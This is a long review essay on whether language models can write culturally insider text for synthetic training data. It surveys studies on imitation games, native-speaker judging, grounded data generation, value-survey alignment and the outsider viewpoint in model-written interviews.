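Collins and Evans developed the Imitation Game, which is related to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, to test for interactional expertise. A judge exchanges text messages with two people. One belongs to the judge's group and answers honestly, while the other belongs to a different group and pretends to be a member. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and then tries to identify the pretender. If pretenders have mastered the group's talk, judges should do no better than chance.

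Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that in an early version of the imitation game, judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. In a later version, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) gives a plausible explanation: blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk with anyone who is blind.

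Outsider models could be in either position. A model writing about American life is something like the blind person who has listened to sighted people all their life, but when it writes about a small community with few publications, it is more like a sighted student imagining using a white cane.

Arsal and colleagues then ran their own version. Eight blind and eight sighted people described aloud how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges rated the transcripts one at a time: 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 sighted people who seldom met anyone blind.

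The descriptions by blind people included things a sighted person would be unlikely to think of. One guide-dog user wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight ahead, because they would act as a shield against cars turning left. A sighted person pretending to be blind mentioned more predictable things, like listening for traffic, finding the button and feeling for the markings with a cane.

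The team's estimates imply that blind judges scored about 0.94 at telling real blind speakers from sighted pretenders, the specialists about 0.68, and the other sighted judges about 0.44, on a scale where zero means guessing. This fits the idea that people learn how a group talks through contact with it, but the judges may also have relied on length, since the genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted pretenders' 184. The team had expected sighted judges to do no better than guessing at spotting blind people who were pretending to see. The estimates suggest they often could spot them, so even lifelong immersion may not make an imitation perfect.

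When a pretender passes, a particular judge has found nothing wrong with a particular set of answers. In the original game this is good evidence that the pretender has knowledge, because the judge is a member of the group and can question any weak answer further, but it doesn't turn the answers into testimony.

Passing also doesn't show that a model can portray a range of people, which matters a great deal for training data. A pretender only has to sound like one plausible member of the group. A model could write 50,000 descriptions of crossing the street that would each pass but all describe the same careful blind person with the same dog. A judge who read only one wouldn't notice the repetition, but a model trained on all of them might learn that blind people are all alike.

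### Thick description and fieldwork by prompt

*Meaning Is Not A Metric*, a 2025 position paper, makes the most ambitious proposal for using language models in this way. It criticises large organisations for responding mainly to what they can count. A music service, for instance, can record how often a listener changes songs, but not whether she is working or having friends over. Anthropologists and literary critics know how to describe that kind of context, but there could never be enough of them to do it for millions of people. The paper therefore proposes that language models write these thick descriptions with human experts.

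The paper's most concrete suggestion concerns qualitative coding, in which social scientists score texts by a written scheme. For example, a researcher might score posts from 0 to 3 for the kind of punctuation people use when enraged. An expert now has to write a new scheme for each study. The paper proposes that a model write the scheme as well as apply it, while professional coders check a sample.

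The paper has no experiments, and it acknowledges that such a system could impose one culture's standards on another and make this harder to see. It also gives insiders a larger role than its main proposal suggests, because it says that expert interpretation must rest on the lived experience of the people concerned. It treats a gambler's talk of "hitting it big" and a researcher's talk of "sparse rewards" as equally necessary, but leaves open where the model would get the gambler's side.

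AlKhamissi and colleagues tested a method they call anthropological prompting, which is meant to imitate long fieldwork by telling the model to think like someone who has done it. In a few lines, they explain to the model that groups have inside and outside ways of answering a question, and that kinship, class, age, place and personal experience all affect what people say. They then describe an Egyptian who took part in the World Values Survey, giving details such as age, region, education and social class, and ask the model to reason for a paragraph before choosing that person's answer.

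With GPT-3.5 and questions in English, exact matches with the real person's answer rose from 24.4 to 28.4 percent. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, rose from 48.3 to 51.0 percent. The scores also became more even across social classes and education levels. The totals are low partly because the team left out cases where an Egyptian and a matching American had given the same answer. Two Egyptians of the same age and class can also disagree, so no model could get every answer right from such a short description.

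The gain is real but small, and it may not come from the anthropology. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer with no reasoning, so any instruction to think first might have helped. The new prompt also contains no information about Egypt, so the model must already have contained whatever knowledge it used. The experiment supports the idea that models contain more knowledge of a culture than their default answers reflect. It doesn't show that a prompt can replace fieldwork, in which ethnographers learn things they didn't know. Choosing an option in a survey is also very different from explaining what a practice means.

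### Can models read ethnography?

If meaning is public and expressed in words, a model should at least be able to find it in a good description. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by asking seven models to label features of 567 ethnographic accounts of rituals from 73 cultures. For 115 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral or how strongly it aroused people, the correct answer was almost always a single expert's label. For six others, which concerned people singing, dancing or moving in unison, two people had labelled each text separately and then resolved their disagreements.

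The team measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the features that are present and seldom reports ones that are absent. DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest on the 115 features, at 0.41. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was almost level, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on movement such as dancing, both of which the texts usually state outright. Scores fell below 0.30 on features a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. Scores were also lower on longer texts, mostly because the models reported more features that weren't there.

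People also found some of the coding hard. On the six features with two coders, agreement averaged 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and ranged from 0.92 for singing in unison to 0.25 for other movements in unison. Models tended to do badly where people disagreed, but the models' agreement with one another averaged only 0.23, so they weren't simply sharing a different reading of the texts.

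The results are evidence against the claim that current models can do this work unsupervised, but weaker evidence against the view that outsiders can learn insider meanings. The labels are etic, meaning that they use an outside analyst's categories, and a member of the community might have no idea how to rate her grandmother's funeral for arousal. The standard is also uncertain. When two people coded the same text, each typically missed about half of the features that the pair later agreed were present. The lone expert who labelled most of the 115 features may have missed many too, in which case some of the features counted as the models' false alarms were in fact present.

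Goodall and colleagues also gave the models short definitions without worked examples, and did not fine-tune them. Two of the seven models were very small, and stronger models have come out since. Repeating the test on models from late 2026 would show how much of the failure was due to the models rather than the task.

Poor reading doesn't necessarily mean poor writing. People can follow a rule they can't state, as Narayan did when she avoided touching the cook. A novelist might write a convincing funeral but be bad at rating one from 0 to 5. Writers can also avoid subjects they don't understand, while a coder has to answer every question about every text.

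Still, the two abilities are connected when a model produces training data. A model that revises its own drafts has to detect bad scenes, and so does an LLM judge that filters the results. If neither can distinguish a frightening ritual from a merely solemn one, they will let mistakes into the data.

Skill at recognising genuine accounts wouldn't show that an outsider can write them, either. The specialists in the street-crossing study were better at recognising them than other sighted people, but nobody asked them to write fake ones. A direct test would be an Imitation Game with a model as the pretender and community members as judges. The judges would write their own questions and would need to read many of the model's texts side by side as well as one at a time.

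## The view that insiders should supply or choose the material

In the third view, members of the culture supply what the model tends to lack, such as source texts, topics or verdicts on its drafts, and the model generates text in large quantities. The first two views instead concern whether one author, human or model, can write what a practice means from the inside.

Having insiders choose the material is cheaper than having them write all of it, and it also makes use of knowledge they can't put into words, since people can often spot a mistake that they could not explain. If someone had read the young Narayan a story in which a child hugs the cook as he serves, she would probably have noticed at once that something was wrong. Spotting mistakes is also faster than writing. A woman who has been to forty harvest suppers may never write about one, but in an afternoon she could reject dozens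 of invented accounts that no neighbour would believe.

Projects vary widely in how much they let members decide. In some, a model chooses the topics and writes the text, and members only check a sample. In others, the model writes from material that members or their institutions published for another purpose. Members have more say when they choose between the model's answers, and still more when they write the text and the model only suggests the next few words.

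### Who picks the topics

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureSynth*, let native speakers decide very little. They merged five library classification systems into 12 broad subjects and 130 narrower ones. GPT-4, prompted to answer "from a local's perspective", then proposed more than 300 detailed topics for each language. Models looked up the topics in sources such as Wikipedia and wrote 19,360 questions and answers in seven languages.

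Two native speakers per language each checked 120 question-answer pairs. On average, they accepted 95.8 percent of the questions as clear and 83.9 percent as culturally relevant, though for Korean only 67 percent were judged relevant. They rated 98.8 percent of the answers as high quality, but under the guidelines they graded answers against Wikipedia, so this mainly shows that the model reproduced Wikipedia faithfully. Checkers could reject bad questions but could not add topics that GPT-4 had missed.

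Zeng and colleagues think developers should not let a model choose the seeds. They argue that models pick well-known cultural symbols, and that when a model expands a seed into more complex ones, the results drift toward Western perspectives. They cite other researchers for this drift and did not measure it themselves. Their closest test was a comparison with CultureSPA, an earlier method that improves a model using its own output. Training a small model that way lowered its scores on two of four cultural tests and raised them on the other two, while training on topics mined from Wikipedia raised all four. The two methods differ in more than their seeds, so this is only weak evidence about drift.

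Mining takes its topics from what people have written, but nobody in the culture chooses them. Much insider meaning concerns ordinary things that nearly every culture has, and the method can miss these because it looks for groups of entries that are nearly all in one language. That works for *jianghu*. But people in many countries have harvest suppers, and entries about them could easily be grouped together whatever their language. The method would then discard the topic, even if a clean bowl is an insult in one valley and a compliment in the next.

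### Writing from local text

With grounding, members' writing has more influence because it supplies content as well as topics. *UPDESH* is a large example, with about 9.5 million items in 13 Indian languages and English. Its makers assumed that reasoning depends little on culture, so they built the reasoning part by having Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model, translate English puzzles, maths problems and comprehension exercises. That part has 7.3 million items, more than three quarters of the total.

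The other 2.15 million items started from Wikipedia pages in each language. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote them:

1. The team collected the pages. For cultural material, it began with Wikipedia's category "Culture of India" and a matching category for the states, and followed the subcategories two or three levels down. This gave 26,800 topics, including festivals, dishes, traditional arts and religious practices.
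2. The model turned each page into a task, such as a summary, a conversation between two characters, or a question that requires information from several parts of the page.
3. For questions, the model then wrote an answer. For creative writing it worked backwards, turning the facts into a story and then writing a request that could have led to it.
4. Software removed items that were in the wrong language or too repetitive. It dropped less than 2 percent of most kinds of item but 17 percent of the translations out of English, partly because the model often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese.
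5. Native speakers rated 2,000 of the remaining items in five languages.

The 15 raters gave the lowest mark in only 27 of about 10,000 ratings, though most of the criteria concerned things like fluency and following instructions. All the raters were graduates, so the worry that educated members speak for everyone else applies here too.

About 374,000 items, or 4 percent of the dataset, are specifically cultural. That is almost exactly 26,800 topics times 14 languages, which suggests the model wrote one item per topic in every language. If so, a question about an Assamese festival also appears in Tamil, and many items describe customs that speakers of the item's language know only as outsiders.

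The team fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, on UPDESH and on three other datasets. UPDESH gave the best result on seven of 12 benchmarks for Llama and eight for Phi-4. With Phi-4, the Wikipedia-based part alone raised the average score for generating text from 28.6 to 32.0, close to the 32.7 from the full dataset, while the translated part alone cut the score to 1.8. Llama needed both parts to do well. The benchmarks mostly test comprehension, translation and summarising.

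To test cultural knowledge, the team had GPT-4o choose the better of two models' answers to practical questions from Indian communities, in about 92,000 comparisons. Models trained on the best version of UPDESH won 71 percent of their comparisons, and those trained on the standard version won 62 percent. Models trained on IndicAlign, a rival dataset that also draws on Wikipedia pages about India, won 67 percent. Training on only the Wikipedia-based part of UPDESH gave a win rate of 52 percent, compared with 46 percent for only the translated part, but the team's rating system ranked the translated part higher. The evidence that grounding helped models write Indian languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that it taught them about Indian life.

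Part of the reason may be that Wikipedia is only partly an insider's account. Tamil speakers presumably write most of Tamil Wikipedia, and they can include things that no English source mentions. But they write in the third person, from published sources, for readers who may know nothing about the subject. An insider who follows these conventions shares an insider's knowledge but writes as an outsider would. The UPDESH team adds that Wikipedia may omit many customs of under-represented communities and favour well-documented urban practices over those of villages and minorities.

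A model that turns such a page into a story has to invent most of the narrative, including the speaker and what she leaves unsaid. A page on the imaginary valley might record that guests leave a little food in the bowl. The model could have a grandmother say this, but if the page omits that a clean bowl shames the host, the model has to get that detail from another source or guess it.

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) used sources closer to everyday speech. They built a small model for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, two dialects with many speakers but little digital text. For its training data, they gave a larger model a local news story or Wikipedia article, along with material such as proverbs, idioms and lines from television programmes. They also gave it a character to write as, drawn from 1,200 short descriptions of a person's values and circumstances that they had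 created from Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the World Values Survey. The larger model then wrote roughly 2.2 million stories, reviews, blog posts, conversations and personal essays in dialect.

On a test of local cultural knowledge marked out of 10, the finished model scored 5.7 for Egypt and 5.9 for Morocco, compared with 2.9 and 2.3 for the standard version of the model it was built on. The improvement can't be attributed to the generated stories alone, because the training data also included about 140,000 real web articles on local culture. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 7.6 for Egypt without this training, although the judge was another Gemma model and may have been biased towards it.

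Egyptians and Moroccans supplied much of this material, but they didn't decide how to use it. Moroccans ticked boxes in a survey, for example, but a model wrote the personal essays based on their answers. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts have little humour or sarcasm, and little of the implicit knowledge that news and encyclopedia articles rarely spell out.

### A national curriculum as the source

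A school curriculum is closer than news or encyclopedia articles to an attempt to say what matters most about a culture. Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, started with South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum, in which experts set out what pupils should learn. They kept 158 of its 357 learning outcomes that were specific to Korea.

Models wrote three differently worded questions for each outcome. Each question had three versions: one mentioned no country, one asked about "our" country and one named Korea. One of the researchers, who grew up and went to school in Korea, checked and edited the questions. The questions were then translated into three more languages, and four open models answered each one at three levels of difficulty, producing 34,128 question-answer pairs. The "our" version gives the question an insider's stance, but the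 answer can still read like a textbook.

To measure how much the curriculum contributed, the team trained Qwen3-14B on the full dataset and, separately, on data produced by the same process without the curriculum. On CLIcK, a test of Korean cultural knowledge, the score rose from 58.7 to 66.2 percent with the curriculum and to 63.6 percent without it. On KorNAT, which tests agreement with Korean social values and common knowledge, it rose from 67.9 to 74.4 percent with the curriculum and to 73.6 percent without it. Across four tests, training without the curriculum produced 57 to 88 percent of the gain from the full dataset. This counts against the view that insiders need to supply the material, at least for knowledge, since the models evidently contained much of what the tests covered.

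The curriculum may also add less insider meaning than its origin suggests, because it describes what a state wants children to learn about their country. Yoo and colleagues call this institutional knowledge rather than the full range of cultural expression, and they warn that a curriculum's biases can pass into a model. The curriculum leaves out, for example, the jokes pupils make about their lessons, which are also part of Korean culture.

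### Native speakers as judges

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) gave members much more to decide. Its dataset has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 rated answers. About two thirds of the questions concern Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and most of the rest concern other countries. Native speakers removed generic questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, from existing collections. Nine models then answered each remaining question, so models wrote nearly all the answers. The native speakers ranked the answers and rated each from 1 to 10 by how well it fitted their culture's expectations.

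The existing collections had few questions about social norms or everyday common sense, so native speakers wrote about 650 new ones. The Chinese and Arabic writers were students living abroad, and the Japanese writers were workers who had lived abroad. They looked for ideas by searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". This is a sensible way to find what people at home take for granted, but it favours customs that stand out in a foreign city and is unlikely to turn up a dispute that only matters within one village.

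For preference tuning, the team paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o then scored the tuned models from 1 to 10 on 150 new questions per culture, comparing their answers with human-written ones. Its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers, at 0.93. The average scores before and after tuning were:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
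|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens models that already have some knowledge of a culture but can't make up for missing knowledge. Mistral's results fit this well, since it hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese, and its Chinese scores fell on questions about culturally specific things and about proverbs and slang. Llama's results fit less well, because it started almost as low in Chinese and gained more than any other model. Perhaps Llama already had knowledge that didn't appear in its usual answers, and tuning on the rankings changed which kind of answer it gave.

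The team also tuned the models on general-purpose preference data. CARE did better than every general set in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. One Japanese set had 17 times as many examples as CARE and one Arabic set had three times as many, while the Chinese sets were about the same size as CARE. Since the general sets were not about culture, this comparison shows the combined value of cultural questions and native verdicts.

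Another of the team's comparisons comes closer to separating them. MAPO, an existing method, used CARE's questions but ignored the native speakers' rankings. It had each model write several answers and ranked them automatically with the help of a small translation program. Across the 12 combinations, tuning on the native rankings raised scores by an average of about 0.38 points, compared with about 0.27 for MAPO. So the native rankings helped, but much of the benefit may have come from training on the right questions. People had chosen or written those questions too, so the result still supports giving members of a culture a say in the topics.

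The best evidence for involving insiders comes from a test comparing their knowledge with what a web search finds. Researchers asked native speakers which questions they could answer without looking anything up, and had GPT-4o score the best of the top ten Google results for each question. Chinese speakers knew the answers to all the everyday common-sense questions and 96 percent of those about social norms, but search results scored below 3 out of 10 on both. Search did better on proverbs and slang, scoring 6.5, while speakers knew 56 percent of the answers.

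For common sense and norms, searching in English also found better answers than searching in the local language. One such question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. Outsiders have more reason than insiders to write this down, as with the colour of a bride's dress. Even so, GPT-4o scored 9.0 on the Chinese common-sense questions, although it was grading its own answers. What a search can't easily find may still be in a large model's training text.

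When a second group of native speakers rated a sample of CARE's answers, their agreement with the first group was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that CARE's verdicts are reliable for the topics it covered, but the team had left out sensitive and controversial topics because people's views on them differ. A model answer to the question of whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. That is accurate and neutral, but it describes the disagreement from outside. A story might instead show a grandfather bringing the tofu home and his daughter opening every window.

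### When the model drafts first

Members who only rank answers don't write them. They could instead write with a model's help, but its suggestions may make their writing more like the model's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country.

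Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could press a key to accept a suggestion. The others wrote without help.

The Indians relied on the suggestions more, taking an average of 53 percent of their text from the model, compared with 42 percent for the Americans. The suggestions also made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier correctly identified a writer's country 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell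 from 82.9 to 60 percent.

Some convergence is inevitable when the same model writes half of everyone's text, and it would happen with an Indian model too. But the Indians moved slightly more toward the Americans' unaided style than the Americans moved toward theirs, and both shifts were small. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of those writing alone. Those numbers are too small to show that the model changed anyone's tastes, and most people typed past the first suggestion to get to what they wanted.

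The descriptions changed more noticeably than the choices. One Indian writing alone about biryani described making it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who accepted suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices" and wrote that it melts in the mouth. The pair shows that an Indian writer can describe an Indian dish in generic terms that seem written for outsiders, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the difference was.

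Someone who defends dividing the work can reply that the insider should go first. When Agarwal and colleagues tried out the system before the experiment, its suggestions became Indian once the preceding text gave an Indian context. An insider could therefore write the opening, or tell the whole anecdote in a few lines, before the model adds anything. The researchers also propose that writing tools ask people for samples of their writing or information about their background. These remedies are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. It also used crowdworkers, who earned $2 for the whole study and had good reason to accept a quick ending to a sentence. People who cared about the dataset might accept fewer of the model's suggestions.

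Ranking avoids this pressure, since a judge who compares finished answers saves no typing by preferring the model's words. But choosing among drafts can't add what none of them contains. Suppose nine models describe the harvest supper and none of the descriptions explains what a clean bowl means. A woman from the valley can rank the least wrong version first, but the explanation will still be missing. Even if she gives that version 4 out of 10 and the others less, a method that pairs the best answer with the worst will train the model to prefer it.

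Using nine models instead of one makes this less likely, because only one of them has to include the detail about the bowl. Developers could also let judges reject every draft and write down what is missing. That would supply the detail, but the sentence that mattered would then be native-speaker data, and someone would have to pay the judge to write it.

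## Whose viewpoint models write from by default

A developer who asks for a thousand stories about family life in Lagos probably doesn't say who is telling each story, to whom, or what the teller takes for granted. The model fills in these details, and if it does so the same way each time, the whole dataset will share a viewpoint that nobody chose. This matters less if the default is only a habit, because a better prompt can change it. But if the default reflects things the model has never learned, a prompt can change little besides the tone.

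### Comparing models' values with people's

Most of the evidence about values comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, politics and social life since the 1980s. It surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers put the same questions to a model and measure how much its answers differ from those of each country's respondents.

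Many of them use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. As *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the map places each country by its people's answers to questions on ten indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. A model that answers the same questions also gets a position on the map.

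An early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), found that five GPT models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming another country in the prompt changed their answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented many countries in turn, their answers for all of them clustered near the middle of almost every scale, making the countries look far more alike than they are.

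Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, repeated the exercise with recent models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8), Alibaba (Qwen3.6-Plus) and Google (Gemini 3.6 Flash). They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer. One version of the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", and another named one of 40 countries.

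When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from a country's real position on the map. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models evidently contain a good deal of information about national values that they don't use until prompted, which supports the idea that the default is partly a habit.

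The default's distance from most countries doesn't prove that it is Western, and the errors that remained after the prompt named a country give only weak support to that reading. GPT, Claude and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, the end of the map where rich Western countries sit, but Gemini did not. On the other axis, Qwen erred towards secular values and the other three erred slightly towards traditional ones. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries with the largest errors. Most of these have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

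The models' picture of each country was also slightly out of date. Daryani and colleagues found that the survey round that best matched each model's answers about a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only about half of the movement. A model writing a story in which a grandmother and granddaughter quarrel about marriage may therefore give the two women more similar values than they would have in life.

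Prompting a model in a country's language doesn't reliably produce that country's viewpoint, so it is no substitute for naming the country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. Asking in the respondents' own language instead of English moved Gemini's answers slightly closer to the respondents' real answers, but moved the other three models' answers slightly further away. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between models with Arabic.

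### How much the form of the question matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that scores like these may reflect the test more than the model. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, survey questions with four possible answers. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's wording instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, yet the models' average answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

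Their best example concerns the value of human lives. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues let it answer that it had no preference, it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. A researcher who used only one format would therefore have reached a very different conclusion about the model depending on which format it was, though the forced choice might bring out leanings that a polite answer hides.

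They also tested whether models could answer as people from 15 countries. With a version of AlKhamissi and colleagues' anthropological prompt, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as different nations' answers differed from each other. Even with prompts that software had optimised on real answers, they differed nearly twice as much.

That result is much worse than the one Daryani and colleagues got a year later. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the method probably matters too. A model that picks a single option will often be far from a national average, because national averages are close together. Daryani and colleagues instead asked models ten times per question to estimate the spread of answers in a population, and they cite another team's finding that rewording the prompt hardly changes such estimates. The criticism therefore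 applies most to studies that took one answer to one wording. Khan and colleagues say that surveys of models are generally unreliable but not worthless, and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

Another of their objections applies to the newer studies too. They grouped countries by a few cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those from all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both real people and models. A model that is right about how religious Egyptians are may be quite wrong about how much they trust the courts. Wedgwood and colleagues' results fit this, since naming a country helped most with religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult.

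The survey evidence is good enough to conclude that models have a default viewpoint, that it matches most countries poorly, and that older models' answers leaned towards the West, but not to locate a model's viewpoint exactly. It is also limited evidence about writing, because survey answers describe a viewpoint in little detail. Researchers have to examine the texts themselves to identify the viewpoint they are written from.

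### A reporter far from home

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) criticizes models for often telling stories about other cultures "through an outsider's lens". In one example, a Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist dictator, because he had a lasting impact on the country. He did have that impact, but a Romanian adult would be unlikely to recommend him to a child as a role model.

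To measure how common one form of the problem is, *InsideOut* used 4,000 prompts that tell a model to play a journalist and write an interview about the culture of one of ten countries. The model writes both sides of the conversation. The prompts vary the interviewee's name, age, sex and occupation, so the interviewee might be Lihua, a 30-year-old dancer in China, or Henry, a 50-year-old writer in the United States. The prompts don't give the journalist's nationality.

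The team collected scripts from GPT-4o and four small open models, all from 2024 or shortly before. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, decided whether the interviewer's wording marked the interviewer as an outsider to the interviewee's culture. Two students did the same for 100 scripts. Agreement was moderate, at 0.60 between the students and 0.53 among the students and the judge, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six other models did much worse when the team tried them as judges, so a different judge could have produced different figures.

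The study turns these verdicts into three measures. The cultural externality percentage is the share of a country's scripts in which the reporter seems to be an outsider. The cultural perspective deviation is the standard deviation of that share across the ten countries, which would be zero if the share were the same for every country. The cultural alignment gap is the difference in average share between two groups of countries, here the United States and the other nine. With GPT-4o, the reporter seemed to be an outsider in 6.50 percent of the American scripts, compared with an average of 58.22 percent for the other nine countries, a gap of 51.72 percentage points.

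The other models behaved in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of scripts with an outsider's stance, and the last column gives the gap in percentage points:

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Average of nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 72.5 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 39.5 | 48.9 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 20.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
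| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 86.6 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 79.2 | 60.2 | 39.2 |

Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, but their reporters' home country was more often the United States than China. This may be partly because the prompts were in English. The low figures for India in two of the models are harder to explain.

The scripts also differed in subject matter. The team looked for the words that most distinguished each country's scripts from all the others. The American words included "inclusion", "individualism", "immigrants" and "systemic". China's included "piety", "dragon" and "lantern", Pakistan's "prophet", "devotion" and "sacrifice", and Papua New Guinea's "tribes", "feathers" and "headdresses". The American scripts discussed society, while the others described traditions. The method exaggerates this contrast a little because it discards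 whatever the scripts have in common. But distinctive words don't have to be about festivals, as the American list shows.

### Why the gap arises, and what rewriting does to it

*InsideOut* reduced GPT-4o's tendency to write as an outsider by giving it written guidelines on fair interviewing, such as asking open questions and avoiding assumptions. The paper had first tested whether the bias came from knowing too little about a country. It gave the model the five most relevant documents from a collection about each culture, drawn in one version from Wikipedia and in another from Reddit, but this did not reduce the bias. The paper concludes that the model had lacked awareness of what fairness requires.

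The second half of that argument is weak, because an instruction can change a model's behaviour whatever caused it. The first half is more useful here. Adding facts about a culture did not change the writer's viewpoint, which is good evidence that knowledge and stance can vary separately. It also suggests that grounding a model in local text won't by itself make it write like a local.

The team then had models criticise and rewrite their own scripts. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4o reviewed each script up to three times, listing problems and planning changes before it rewrote anything. This cut the gap by 78 percent, but only because the outsider share for the United States rose from almost nothing to 80 percent. The share for the nine other countries also rose, from about 60 to 93 percent. The gap narrowed for the same reason with every model and method the team tried.

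In the first draft of the interview with Henry, for example, the reporter brought up Thanksgiving as though everyone knew what it was. The reviewing model objected to that assumption, and by the final draft the reporter was asking Henry how he would explain the holiday to someone unfamiliar with it. This change is defensible as fairness in journalism, but it is wrong for training data meant to carry an insider's perspective, because it removes the one case in which the model had been writing as an insider. Nobody in the study tried to make the reporter as familiar with Lusaka as with Ohio, so it is still unclear whether the models could have done it.

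The reporter's role might also explain the outsider viewpoint, since journalists write for readers who weren't there, and phrases in the prompts such as "news correspondent" and "on-the-ground" suggest someone sent from abroad. But the same phrases produced an insider when the interview took place in the United States. The simplest explanation is that the model imagined an American reporter writing for Americans. That may be a fair guess about a request in English, but it is still a default viewpoint. Prompts in Chinese or Spanish would show whether the imagined reporter's nationality changes with the language. Adding a few more rich countries would also help, because the United States was the only Western country on the list, so the results don't show whether the viewpoint is American or generally Western.

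The judge looked only at the interviewer's side, but the model also wrote the replies, in which it speaks as a member of the culture. A script could have a foreign reporter and still have a convincing Zambian dancer. The words typical of each country give some reason to doubt that the dancers were convincing, but the study didn't measure whether they were.

### Insider tone and warmth

Most requests to a chatbot assign it no role. Pawar and colleagues studied that situation with a framework called FRANZ, which they applied to 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit forums linked to seven countries. The forums cover everyday subjects such as Korean food and Indian taxes. The researchers gave each question to three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B), along with the name of the forum and an instruction to be helpful.

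All three models wrote mostly as outsiders, though Ministral took an insider's stance more often than the other two. This default is easier to defend than the reporter's. A chatbot has never eaten at the Seoul restaurant it recommends, so "we always go on Sundays" would be a lie. But a made-up narrator in a training story doesn't mislead anyone that way, as long as developers label the story as synthetic.

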